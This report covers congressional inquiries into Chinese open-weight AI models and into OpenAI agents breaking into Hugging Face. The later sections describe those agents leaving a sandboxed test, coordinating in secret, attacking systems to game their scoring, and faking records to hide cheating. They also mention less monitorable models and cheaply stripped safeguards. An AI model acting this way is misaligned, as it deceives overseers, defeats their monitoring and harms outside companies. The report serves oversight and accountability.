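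Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. But the survey covered founders in Y Combinator's network, and the figure includes models from every country, not just China.

The committees' main price figure is that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, though this is the maximum difference. Uren points out that the committees did not estimate the cost of running a model on a company's own computers, which requires expensive processors and engineers to maintain them. Companies with the strictest data protection may therefore save much less than the committees' figure implies.

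### The five findings

The House Homeland Security Committee published the joint report with these findings:

1. Companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
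4. China deliberately distributes open-weight models to increase foreign dependence, with state support, and has begun trying to make money from that dependence.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour or security.

The companies' answers support the second finding well. The first is plausible, though the available figures can't give a reliable national total.

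The third finding combines a claim about extraction with one about training data. The extraction claim relies heavily on federal investigations of distillation, which don't show how much the copied answers helped. The training data comes from American data-labelling companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These companies typically pay people to write or correct examples for developers. Buying this work from a willing seller is different from opening fraudulent accounts to copy a model's answers.

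The chairmen support their fourth finding with a Chinese government instruction to build an open-source AI system with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who said the approach combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The instruction is good evidence that China wants its models to spread. The researchers' wording is weaker evidence of official policy, because academics often describe government plans in terms that officials have not adopted.

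American officials have similar ambitions. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House wrote that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value" (quoted in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*).

State support also doesn't fully explain the low prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with enough servers can host a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Chinese subsidies may have helped pay for the training, but an American host can offer the finished model cheaply without any subsidy from Beijing.

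### The 12 recommendations

The committees arranged their recommendations under five headings in the report. In practice, the proposals do four main things:

| Aim | What the committees recommend |
|---|---|
| Build an alternative | Start a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and government customers |
| Trace and test models | Set a standard for recording where models come from, create an AI bill of materials and systematically evaluate Chinese models |
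| Restrict their use | Keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Strengthen defences and deter copying | Share threat information, penalise illicit extraction and work with allies |

An AI bill of materials lists the models and components in a product and where each came from. This responds to the first finding. If Anysphere's customers know that Composer 2 started as Kimi K2.5, they can decide what checks they need before using its code.

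The proposed federal ban would extend an existing one. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Uren considers the national programme the best recommendation because Chinese open-weight models are better than those American developers have published. The committees also suggested a research competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They want American developers to have lawful access to frontier models' answers for training.

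Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object to that last idea, which he calls a framework for domestic distillation. The Manhattan Institute would instead give leading developers clearer antitrust protection to cooperate on security if they regularly released capable open-weight models. Either approach would have to give companies a reason to help competitors who might take their customers.

### Data flow to China and hidden defects

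The committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or exposed anyone's data, and they alleged neither in their five findings. The classified annex might contain more evidence, but that possibility can't support a public claim against the companies.

When the inquiry began, Moolenaar said Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere if the Chinese government asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The companies would first have to receive that data, and Alibaba does not automatically receive Airbnb customers' messages when Airbnb runs a downloaded Qwen model on American servers.

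Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that the important question is who "owns and operates" the server. A company that sends customer records to DeepSeek's own service takes a much greater risk of exposing them to the Chinese government than one that runs the model on servers DeepSeek doesn't control. Committee staff can find out which a company is doing by asking for its hosting contracts and the records of where its AI system sends data.

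Even on American servers, a defective or hijacked agent could send data out through a tool it is allowed to use. But investigators would need evidence of that behaviour, such as a network log or a test that reproduces it.

Moolenaar also said in April that the models introduced "hidden vulnerabilities". By November, the chairmen claimed more narrowly that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways ordinary evaluations might not detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and argues that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to find, so organisations should plan for them wherever a model comes from.

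Uren's objection is fair, but a model's origin can still matter because Chinese law could require its developer to help the state. The Manhattan Institute says independent testing found that several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. This is better evidence than a general warning, but it doesn't prove sabotage, because such a pattern could also arise by accident during training.

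A committee could test the concern by asking independent programmers to compare code from Composer 2 and an American coding model. The programmers should change only the customer's stated identity between tests, review the results without knowing which model produced them, and repeat each test many times. If one model consistently wrote worse code for Tibetan organisations, for example, the committee could raise that specific problem with the model's developer.

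### Cyber misuse and the South Korean banks

The committees have better evidence that criminals can use Chinese models for cyberattacks. They mainly cite South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Security testers use such tools, with the owner's permission, to look for ways into a network, but criminals can use them too.

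The case shows why defenders should take capable open-weight models seriously. The chairmen add that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A criminal group that expects to steal from a bank could easily afford that.

But the attacker chose the DeepSeek model and could have used it whatever AI the banks had bought, so the attack does not show that using a Chinese model makes a bank less safe. If DoorDash removed every Chinese model, criminals would still have their copies. Sharing threat information and fixing software flaws would do more to prevent similar attacks than banning Chinese models from federal contracts.

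Committees also need to ask how much the DeepSeek model helped the attacker, and whether the attack could have succeeded with the testing tool alone or with an American model. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's closed Claude model in 2025, so a closed model from an American developer does not guarantee protection. Investigators would need the attacker's tools and logs to estimate the DeepSeek model's contribution, and the South Korean authorities are more likely to have them than the House committees.

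### Commercial dependence

The companies' evidence best supports the concern about dependence. Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and DoorDash expected a replacement to take six months. Engineers would have to test a new model on the company's tasks, adjust its instructions and perhaps retrain it. The new model might still do some jobs worse.

The chairmen say Chinese developers have begun to change their commercial terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the restrictions might cover open-weight models.

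A restriction on future releases would not stop downloaded models from working. Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen, though it might miss later improvements. A company that planned to build its next product on the next Chinese model would have a bigger problem. Developers outside China also set new licence terms. France's Mistral AI, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that want to sell access to Mistral Large 4.

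Dependence becomes more dangerous if the Chinese developer also runs the service, because it could then raise the price or cut off access immediately. American hosting and a tested alternative both weaken this control. Committees could ask large users how long they could continue without new Chinese releases and whether they have ever practised switching models.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tough policy towards China, expects companies and utilities to put low initial costs ahead of security, "as always" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's safeguards suggest that this is not true of every company, but the committees did not examine any utilities, so their inquiry did not test his claim about that sector.

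### What the Democrats wanted

The two Republican chairmen wrote the foreword, and the report's table of contents lists no minority views. Readers therefore can't tell from the report which findings the committees' Democrats accepted.

Before the report came out, Ro Khanna, the China committee's ranking member, told Rogin and Frankel that relying on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models would not be enough for the United States to lead in AI. "We've got to lead on open-source in America," he said. His position fits the recommendation for a national open-weight programme, but it doesn't show that he supports the proposed bans.

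The programme is probably the easiest part of the report for Democrats to continue. It addresses the reason companies gave for choosing Chinese models, whereas a ban would leave them to find another model that did the same work at an acceptable price. It would need money, and Congress would have to decide whether to help existing developers or support new competitors.

### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

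The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Many small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a programme, which grew to about $5 billion, to remove and replace the equipment.

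The 2012 inquiry had one advantage over the new one, which was that its Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, and its ranking Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger, issued their report together. Even with support from both parties, Congress did not provide the first large sum for replacing equipment until late 2020, and it did not fully fund the programme until December 2024. Rural carriers had to keep old equipment running while they waited for enough money to replace it.

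That delay is a good reason to deal with AI dependence early, but downloaded models differ from network equipment in several ways:

- Control: A network supplier may maintain its equipment and send software updates for years. Downloaded weights stay the same unless the user changes them, so the original developer can't quietly add a defect later.
- Data: Network equipment carries other people's calls and messages. An AI model also handles sensitive information, but its user can keep that information on computers the developer can't reach.
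- Replacement: Nobody has to climb a tower to replace an AI model. Engineers may still need months to test and adapt another one, as DoorDash's estimate shows.
- Tracing: Workers can find a radio on a tower. Someone can rename an AI model, modify it and put it inside another product without telling customers where it came from.

The chairmen are right that tracing could be harder for AI. An AI bill of materials would help if suppliers prepared it while they still remember which models they used. The comparison is less convincing on cost, because the $5 billion figure is for network equipment, not for removing software. Congress could get a better estimate by asking several large users what they would replace, how much staff time it would take and what they would use instead.

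Sharma (2026) makes a stronger comparison with Huawei in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. She argues that Chinese companies give away the weights, then sell the products and services customers need alongside them. A company that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud could come to depend on Alibaba for both the model and the cloud service. It would avoid much of that dependence by downloading Qwen and renting servers from an American supplier.

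### Cursor's plans and the new Congress

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's owner, Anysphere, in August for about $60 billion. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reported that Anysphere later told the committees it planned "to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere did not promise to stop using them, and in late November, Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026) reported that the company had given no public timetable and named no replacement for Kimi.

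The inquiry may have encouraged Cursor to reconsider using Kimi, but Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also had a commercial reason to replace it. SpaceX develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped train. Investigators could ask when Cursor first considered replacing Kimi and whether any documents mention the committees' letters. If the discussions began with the acquisition, the inquiry probably had less influence.

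Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC on the report, and Cursor, SpaceX and DoorDash did not respond, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. We can't tell from this whether they accepted the recommendations. Staff could ask each company for an update after six months, the time DoorDash said it would need to switch.

The Trump administration was already considering rules to discourage Chinese models when the committees published their findings. Reuters had reported that same week that officials might require companies to disclose their use of such models, according to its article *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. If the administration adopts that rule, the committees' report alone shouldn't get credit for it.

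When Democrats take over the House in January, they will have to decide who continues the inquiry, since the China committee may not be re-created. A new panel on AI might also want to take up the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out such a panel by October, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Whoever takes over can start with the companies' documents and question the utilities, hospitals and banks that the first inquiry left out.

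## An inquiry followed through: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The harm was clear from the start in the OpenAI inquiry, unlike in the one into Chinese models, because OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Members of Congress wanted to know what OpenAI knew beforehand, and OpenAI holds most of the records that would show this.

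### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had lowered their guardrails for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out through a previously unknown software flaw, broke into Hugging Face and took data.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. A week later it said the models had also got into accounts on other services. MeriTalk reports that there were four of these services and that OpenAI found no evidence of broader effects on them.

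### The first requests

Sam Altman went to the Capitol on 29 July to discuss OpenAI's upcoming models with senators, as Rozen reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (2026). That week, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, raised the break-in at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing and asked a witness about the need for federal testing.

Outside groups wanted a formal investigation. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued for one on 30 July in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). The next day Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations published an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They argued that the break-in resulted from OpenAI's own decisions, because the company had designed the test, set the agents' goals and controlled the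 safeguards.

Also on 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked Altman for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), says Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the attack before OpenAI contacted it. Ogles and Ramirez also noted that guardrails can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack, a problem other members mostly did not raise. Their request had support from both parties and came from a subcommittee that oversees CISA, but it set no deadline and listed no questions. There is no public record of whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

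On 10 August House Democrats sent two longer letters, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-two signed a letter to Anthropic, whose agents had reportedly got into three companies. Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California led the letter to OpenAI, which had 29 signatures, including those of Ramirez and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee. The signatories could not compel an answer because they were in the minority.

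Casar (2026) and his colleagues asked 23 questions, many of them in several parts, and wanted replies by 24 August. Some of the most useful were:

- Did OpenAI identify the break-in before or after Hugging Face did?
- How many times in the past year had a model inside the company acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events had OpenAI disclosed?
- How had OpenAI classified these models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that matches its safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, and were the required safeguards in place before the test?
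- What does OpenAI still not know about the incident?

The last question lets the company admit uncertainty, and staff could use a good answer to decide what to ask next. The members wasted another question asking OpenAI to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no engineer could honestly do.

They also asked OpenAI to publish the incident logs. OpenAI had a defensible reason to refuse, because raw logs could contain Hugging Face's data or details useful to another attacker. A request to let committee staff read the logs in private would have been harder to refuse.

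### Six days inside OpenAI

The nonprofit METR published an assessment of the break-in on 26 August. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved and coordinated. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, their report is 91 pages long, and the law did not require OpenAI to disclose this much detail. MeriTalk reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

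These are the main figures:

- More than 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work independently.
- They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked some of the record of what they did. METR described the faking it found as small-scale.

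Casar's August letter, based on what the companies had disclosed by then, said the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR later found that the agents were working together to fool the system that scored them, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They did things as a group that they probably could not have done alone.

The three researchers had six days, and each would have had to read about 3,900 messages and files a day to cover them all. They used AI to help with the analysis and said they could not rule out errors in it.

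Accounts differ on the period the researchers covered. MeriTalk says they mainly examined 7 to 13 July, while Casar says OpenAI let them investigate only 26 June to 13 July. Senator Richard Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, says OpenAI provided data on a single week. The first two accounts are compatible if the researchers concentrated on the final week, but Blumenthal's is harder to reconcile with Casar's. The written agreement between OpenAI and the researchers should show who is right.

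METR's assessment did not cover several important matters. METR noted that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but it did not investigate either. It also did not review how OpenAI conducted its internal investigation or determine when the company learned what the agents were doing.

### OpenAI's reply to Casar

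OpenAI answered Casar on 31 August, a week late. It referred him to METR's assessment, its own blog post, its presentation at the Black Hat security conference, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar had asked for the logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had provided some of them, but Casar wrote that it had failed to release them.

In his follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and asked for full answers by 15 September. He added, citing the published reports, that agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. He also noted that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued both times.

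Casar also listed what OpenAI had left out. In a footnote to its reply, the company mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. It had not said how it classified the models, whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, or what happened to the data and passwords the agents took.

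A company can reasonably point to a published report if the answer is in it. But the assessment covered a few weeks at most, so Casar could not learn from it how often OpenAI's models had exceeded their limits over a year.

### What Hawley says OpenAI knew

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened the first formal Senate investigation on 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure. He chaired the Homeland Security subcommittee that handles disaster management. In a six-page letter, he asked Altman 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October for answers and documents, according to MeriTalk and Stanciuc (2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

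Hawley relied on METR for the scale of the attack but went further than METR on OpenAI's conduct. He wrote that there was evidence OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the evaluations continue, which he called reckless. Mother Jones presented this claim as one Hawley had taken from the METR and Redwood investigation. That investigation had not established when OpenAI found out, so Hawley needs other evidence that OpenAI knew while the evaluations were still running.

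The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are the best evidence on the public record. They show that OpenAI's software flagged something, but not whether anyone read or understood the alerts. If an engineer read the second alert, took it for a fault in the test and closed it, that would suggest poor training or procedures. If a manager knew that agents were reaching the internet and still told the team to carry on, Hawley's word "reckless" would be much easier to defend. The staff messages and incident records he requested could show whether either of these happened.

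He also asked about a second wave of attacks, on OpenAI's internal systems, and about every time since the company's founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Hawley wrote that the outside researchers had been unable to query the unreleased model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He requested the agreements governing the researchers' work.

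Other requests were much broader, covering source code, training materials and internal policies. These would take longer to collect and give OpenAI's lawyers more to dispute. Staff could have asked for the alerts and the messages about them first.

Hawley also cited recent warnings from AI researchers that the technology could kill everyone, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those warnings may be a good reason to investigate AI companies, but they aren't evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

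### Letters from Blumenthal and Van Hollen

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley. Blumenthal (2026) asked seven questions, with answers due on 24 September, and raised evidence from outside the METR assessment. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off the agents' access.

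If that is right, OpenAI knew its agents were coordinating on outside websites before the attack on Hugging Face. But this evidence needs checking, since anyone can post under OpenAI's name. OpenAI could compare the posts with its records of outgoing network traffic. Some of Blumenthal's other sources were posts on X and a discussion on the forum Hacker News. These are useful leads, but a committee should confirm them before publishing them as findings.

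Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the outside researchers' requests and when its board's safety committee learned of the break-in. He objected to OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September after the company disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. If people can't read a model's reasoning, a future investigation would be harder.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made a different request on 10 September, asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models' safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Agency engineers could use raw technical records better than most Senate offices could, but they would do so out of public view.

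OpenAI gave much the same reply to reporters who asked about the senators' letters. It called the incident an important moment for AI safety and said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what happened, what it learned and how it was strengthening security.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing the day before OpenAI's answers were due, so senators questioned witnesses without those answers. None of the five witnesses worked for OpenAI, Hugging Face or a federal agency.

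Chris Painter, METR's president, said the most about the incident itself. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, which means roughly one in 14 took part in the attack. He said the agents had developed ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating. He told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

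Painter also explained that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He wanted companies and the government to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

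Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He was referring to an OpenAI model that researchers had studied the previous year, whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully understandable. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

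Hobbhahn recommended that independent evaluators work inside companies throughout a model's development, which would probably create more work for organisations like his. He also recommended that developers preserve people's ability to inspect a model's reasoning. This would help any investigator. METR's researchers, for example, depended on the agents' transcripts to work out what the agents were trying to do.

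Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building the systems that build later ones, leaving people with less direct control. Hobbhahn thought fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years. Neither forecast is evidence about OpenAI's conduct in July.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was making attacks faster and easier but not necessarily leading to new kinds. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, and he wanted them to have a clearer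 federal contact during an attack.

In the Monterrey case, a person used AI to attack someone, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. A utility might defend itself against both kinds of attack in similar ways, but a law on how developers contain their tests would help only with attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

### Who should pay for the damage

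Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing law offered some ways to hold a developer responsible. Someone harmed by an agent could sue for negligence or under product-liability law, and the FTC could act against unfair or deceptive conduct. Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking statutes usually require proof that a person intended the crime. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

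The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much the dates in June and July matter. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and two ignored alerts could be strong evidence of that. Under strict liability, even a careful developer would have to pay, so a court might not need to know what OpenAI's staff understood, or when.

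Hawley wanted developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do, and had announced a liability bill the day before. This put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump had just signed the voluntary accord with AI executives and called it "morally binding". Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could stop being morally bound.

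The other Republicans spoke more about China than about liability. Joni Ernst of Iowa said China would not pause if America did, and Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to stay competitive. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about transparency and incident reporting. Democrats mostly favoured mandatory safety standards, but Gary Peters of Michigan shared Ernst's worry and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

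Gallego doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet and social media would let AI agents run out of control. His argument is plausible, but we can't infer from censorship rules how carefully a Chinese developer isolates its tests.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against pausing development than against liability, because OpenAI can compensate a company its agents have attacked and keep building models. Large enough damages might still slow a developer down, but the panel included no insurer or economist who could have helped senators estimate by how much.

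### Altman's absence

Hawley said that he had invited Altman to testify and that Altman had declined. OpenAI's spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on a Friday, five days before the hearing. The company also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

Both accounts can be true. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, and Hawley could have invited Altman in his letter three weeks earlier. But the public doesn't get sworn answers from private meetings. Hawley could also have asked for the person who managed the evaluation, who would probably know more than Altman about what happened to the two alerts.

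### What followed the 1 October deadline

There is no public sign that OpenAI sent Hawley the answers or documents he wanted, by 1 October or afterwards. OpenAI may have replied privately, since neither side has to publish the answers. As of 4 December, no congressional subpoena, subcommittee report or second hearing on the break-in had become public.

State and federal enforcers moved faster:

- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of the break-in in September. He subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the hearing, and the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.
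- Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, were also seeking information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.
- In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally enforceable demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.
- By mid-November Bonta had sued OpenAI. He alleged that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

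A legal advocacy group had also sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called that case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the commission could compel the companies to testify before Congress. This appears to be a mistake, because the FTC's demands require companies to respond to the FTC. The investigation could still help Congress, since federal law lets the commission share what it collects with a congressional committee after notifying the company.

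Congress's attention shifted to wider dangers. On 18 November Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the White House to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, plans hearings on AI safety in the new Congress in response to a Government Accountability Office test in which four chatbots helped plan terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

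Hawley will lose the subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take control in January. Andy Kim of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, said at the hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough, so he might want to continue the inquiry. The unanswered letters give a practical reason for mandatory incident reporting, because members had to learn about earlier incidents from researchers and the press.

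### Was Congress pressing hard enough?

Mother Jones called Hawley's investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry and predicted that OpenAI probably wouldn't comply, given how it had treated the House request. The article disclosed that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. So far, there is no public sign that OpenAI has complied.

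In Congress's defence, much of the evidence did not exist until late August. Hawley wrote two weeks after METR published its assessment and held a hearing three weeks later. OpenAI did more than the law required by admitting outside researchers and publishing its own report.

But OpenAI chose how long the researchers stayed and, according to Casar and Blumenthal, which period they could examine. Congress could have asked for the rest and enforced its request. Instead, different members sent OpenAI at least six letters or requests between 31 July and 10 September, with four different deadlines and many overlapping questions. If Hawley and Kim had sent one joint letter asking for the alerts, the messages about them and the researchers' agreement, OpenAI would have found it harder to answer by pointing to its published reports.

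### Questions asked, answered and open

| Question | What the public knows | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn what its agents were doing? | Its systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and Hugging Face had disrupted the attack before OpenAI made contact | Who saw the alerts, what they understood and who let the evaluations continue |
| How many agents took part? | About 700 of roughly 10,000 | What agents did before and after the period the researchers examined |
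| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked | The exact instructions and scoring incentives OpenAI gave them |
| Which models were involved? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | How OpenAI classified the models and whether the required safeguards were in place |
| Had this happened before? | Agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May | How often it happened, and whether OpenAI's agents wrote the posts on the German website |
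| What did the agents take? | Data from Hugging Face, and access to accounts on four other services | What became of the data and passwords |
| Did OpenAI restrict the outside researchers? | They had six days and could not query the unreleased model | Who set the terms and whether OpenAI refused any requests |
| Whom did OpenAI tell? | It says it notified affected organisations | When it first told law enforcement or a federal agency, if it did |
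| Will OpenAI release the logs? | It had not done so when Casar wrote on 2 September | Whether any committee has since seen them in private |
| Who is legally responsible? | Existing law may allow civil claims, and California has sued | How the courts will rule and whether Congress will write a clearer rule |

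## Proposed rules on the models themselves

The inquiry into Chinese models ended with recommendations for rules on where a model comes from, who may use it and where it may go. As of early December 2026, the main federal rules of this sort came from agencies using laws passed in 2018. Several bills are pending in Congress, but any that haven't become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

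| Instrument | What it does | Stage in early December 2026 | Who enforces it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order on DeepSeek | Keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' purchases and systems | In force since July | CISA and contracting officers | Use another Chinese developer's model |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Removes the DeepSeek app from federal devices | Bill, not passed | Office of Management and Budget, and agencies | Reach the same model through a different app |
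| No Adversarial AI Act | Lists adversaries' AI and makes agencies consider excluding it | Bill, in committee when last reported | Federal Acquisition Security Council and agency heads | Sell through an American company |
| AI bill of materials and company disclosure | Record or reveal a model's origin | Proposals, apparently without a bill text | Undecided | Leave the original model off the record |
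| H.R. 8283 | Names foreign distillers and allows sanctions on them | Approved by a House committee, no floor vote | State and Commerce Departments | Collect answers through new intermediaries |
| January 2025 rule on closed weights | Required licences to export the largest closed models | Never enforced, now rescinded | BIS | Publish the weights |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Requires licences when chips abroad serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force, open for comment | BIS | Hide the customer's ownership, or rent less |

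### The federal order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security issued its order on 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, the interagency Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates a supplier and recommends action, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can appeal to a federal court within 60 days. The first order under the law came only in September 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against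 Acronis AG* reports.

Civilian agencies may not buy from DeepSeek or its affiliates. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that they must also remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party product developed using "DeepSeek implementations", a wider category than the purchase ban covers. Contractors must check what they and their subcontractors supplied or used, and report anything built on DeepSeek within three business days of finding it. The military and intelligence agencies have their own orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says the civilian order goes further on products other companies developed with DeepSeek.

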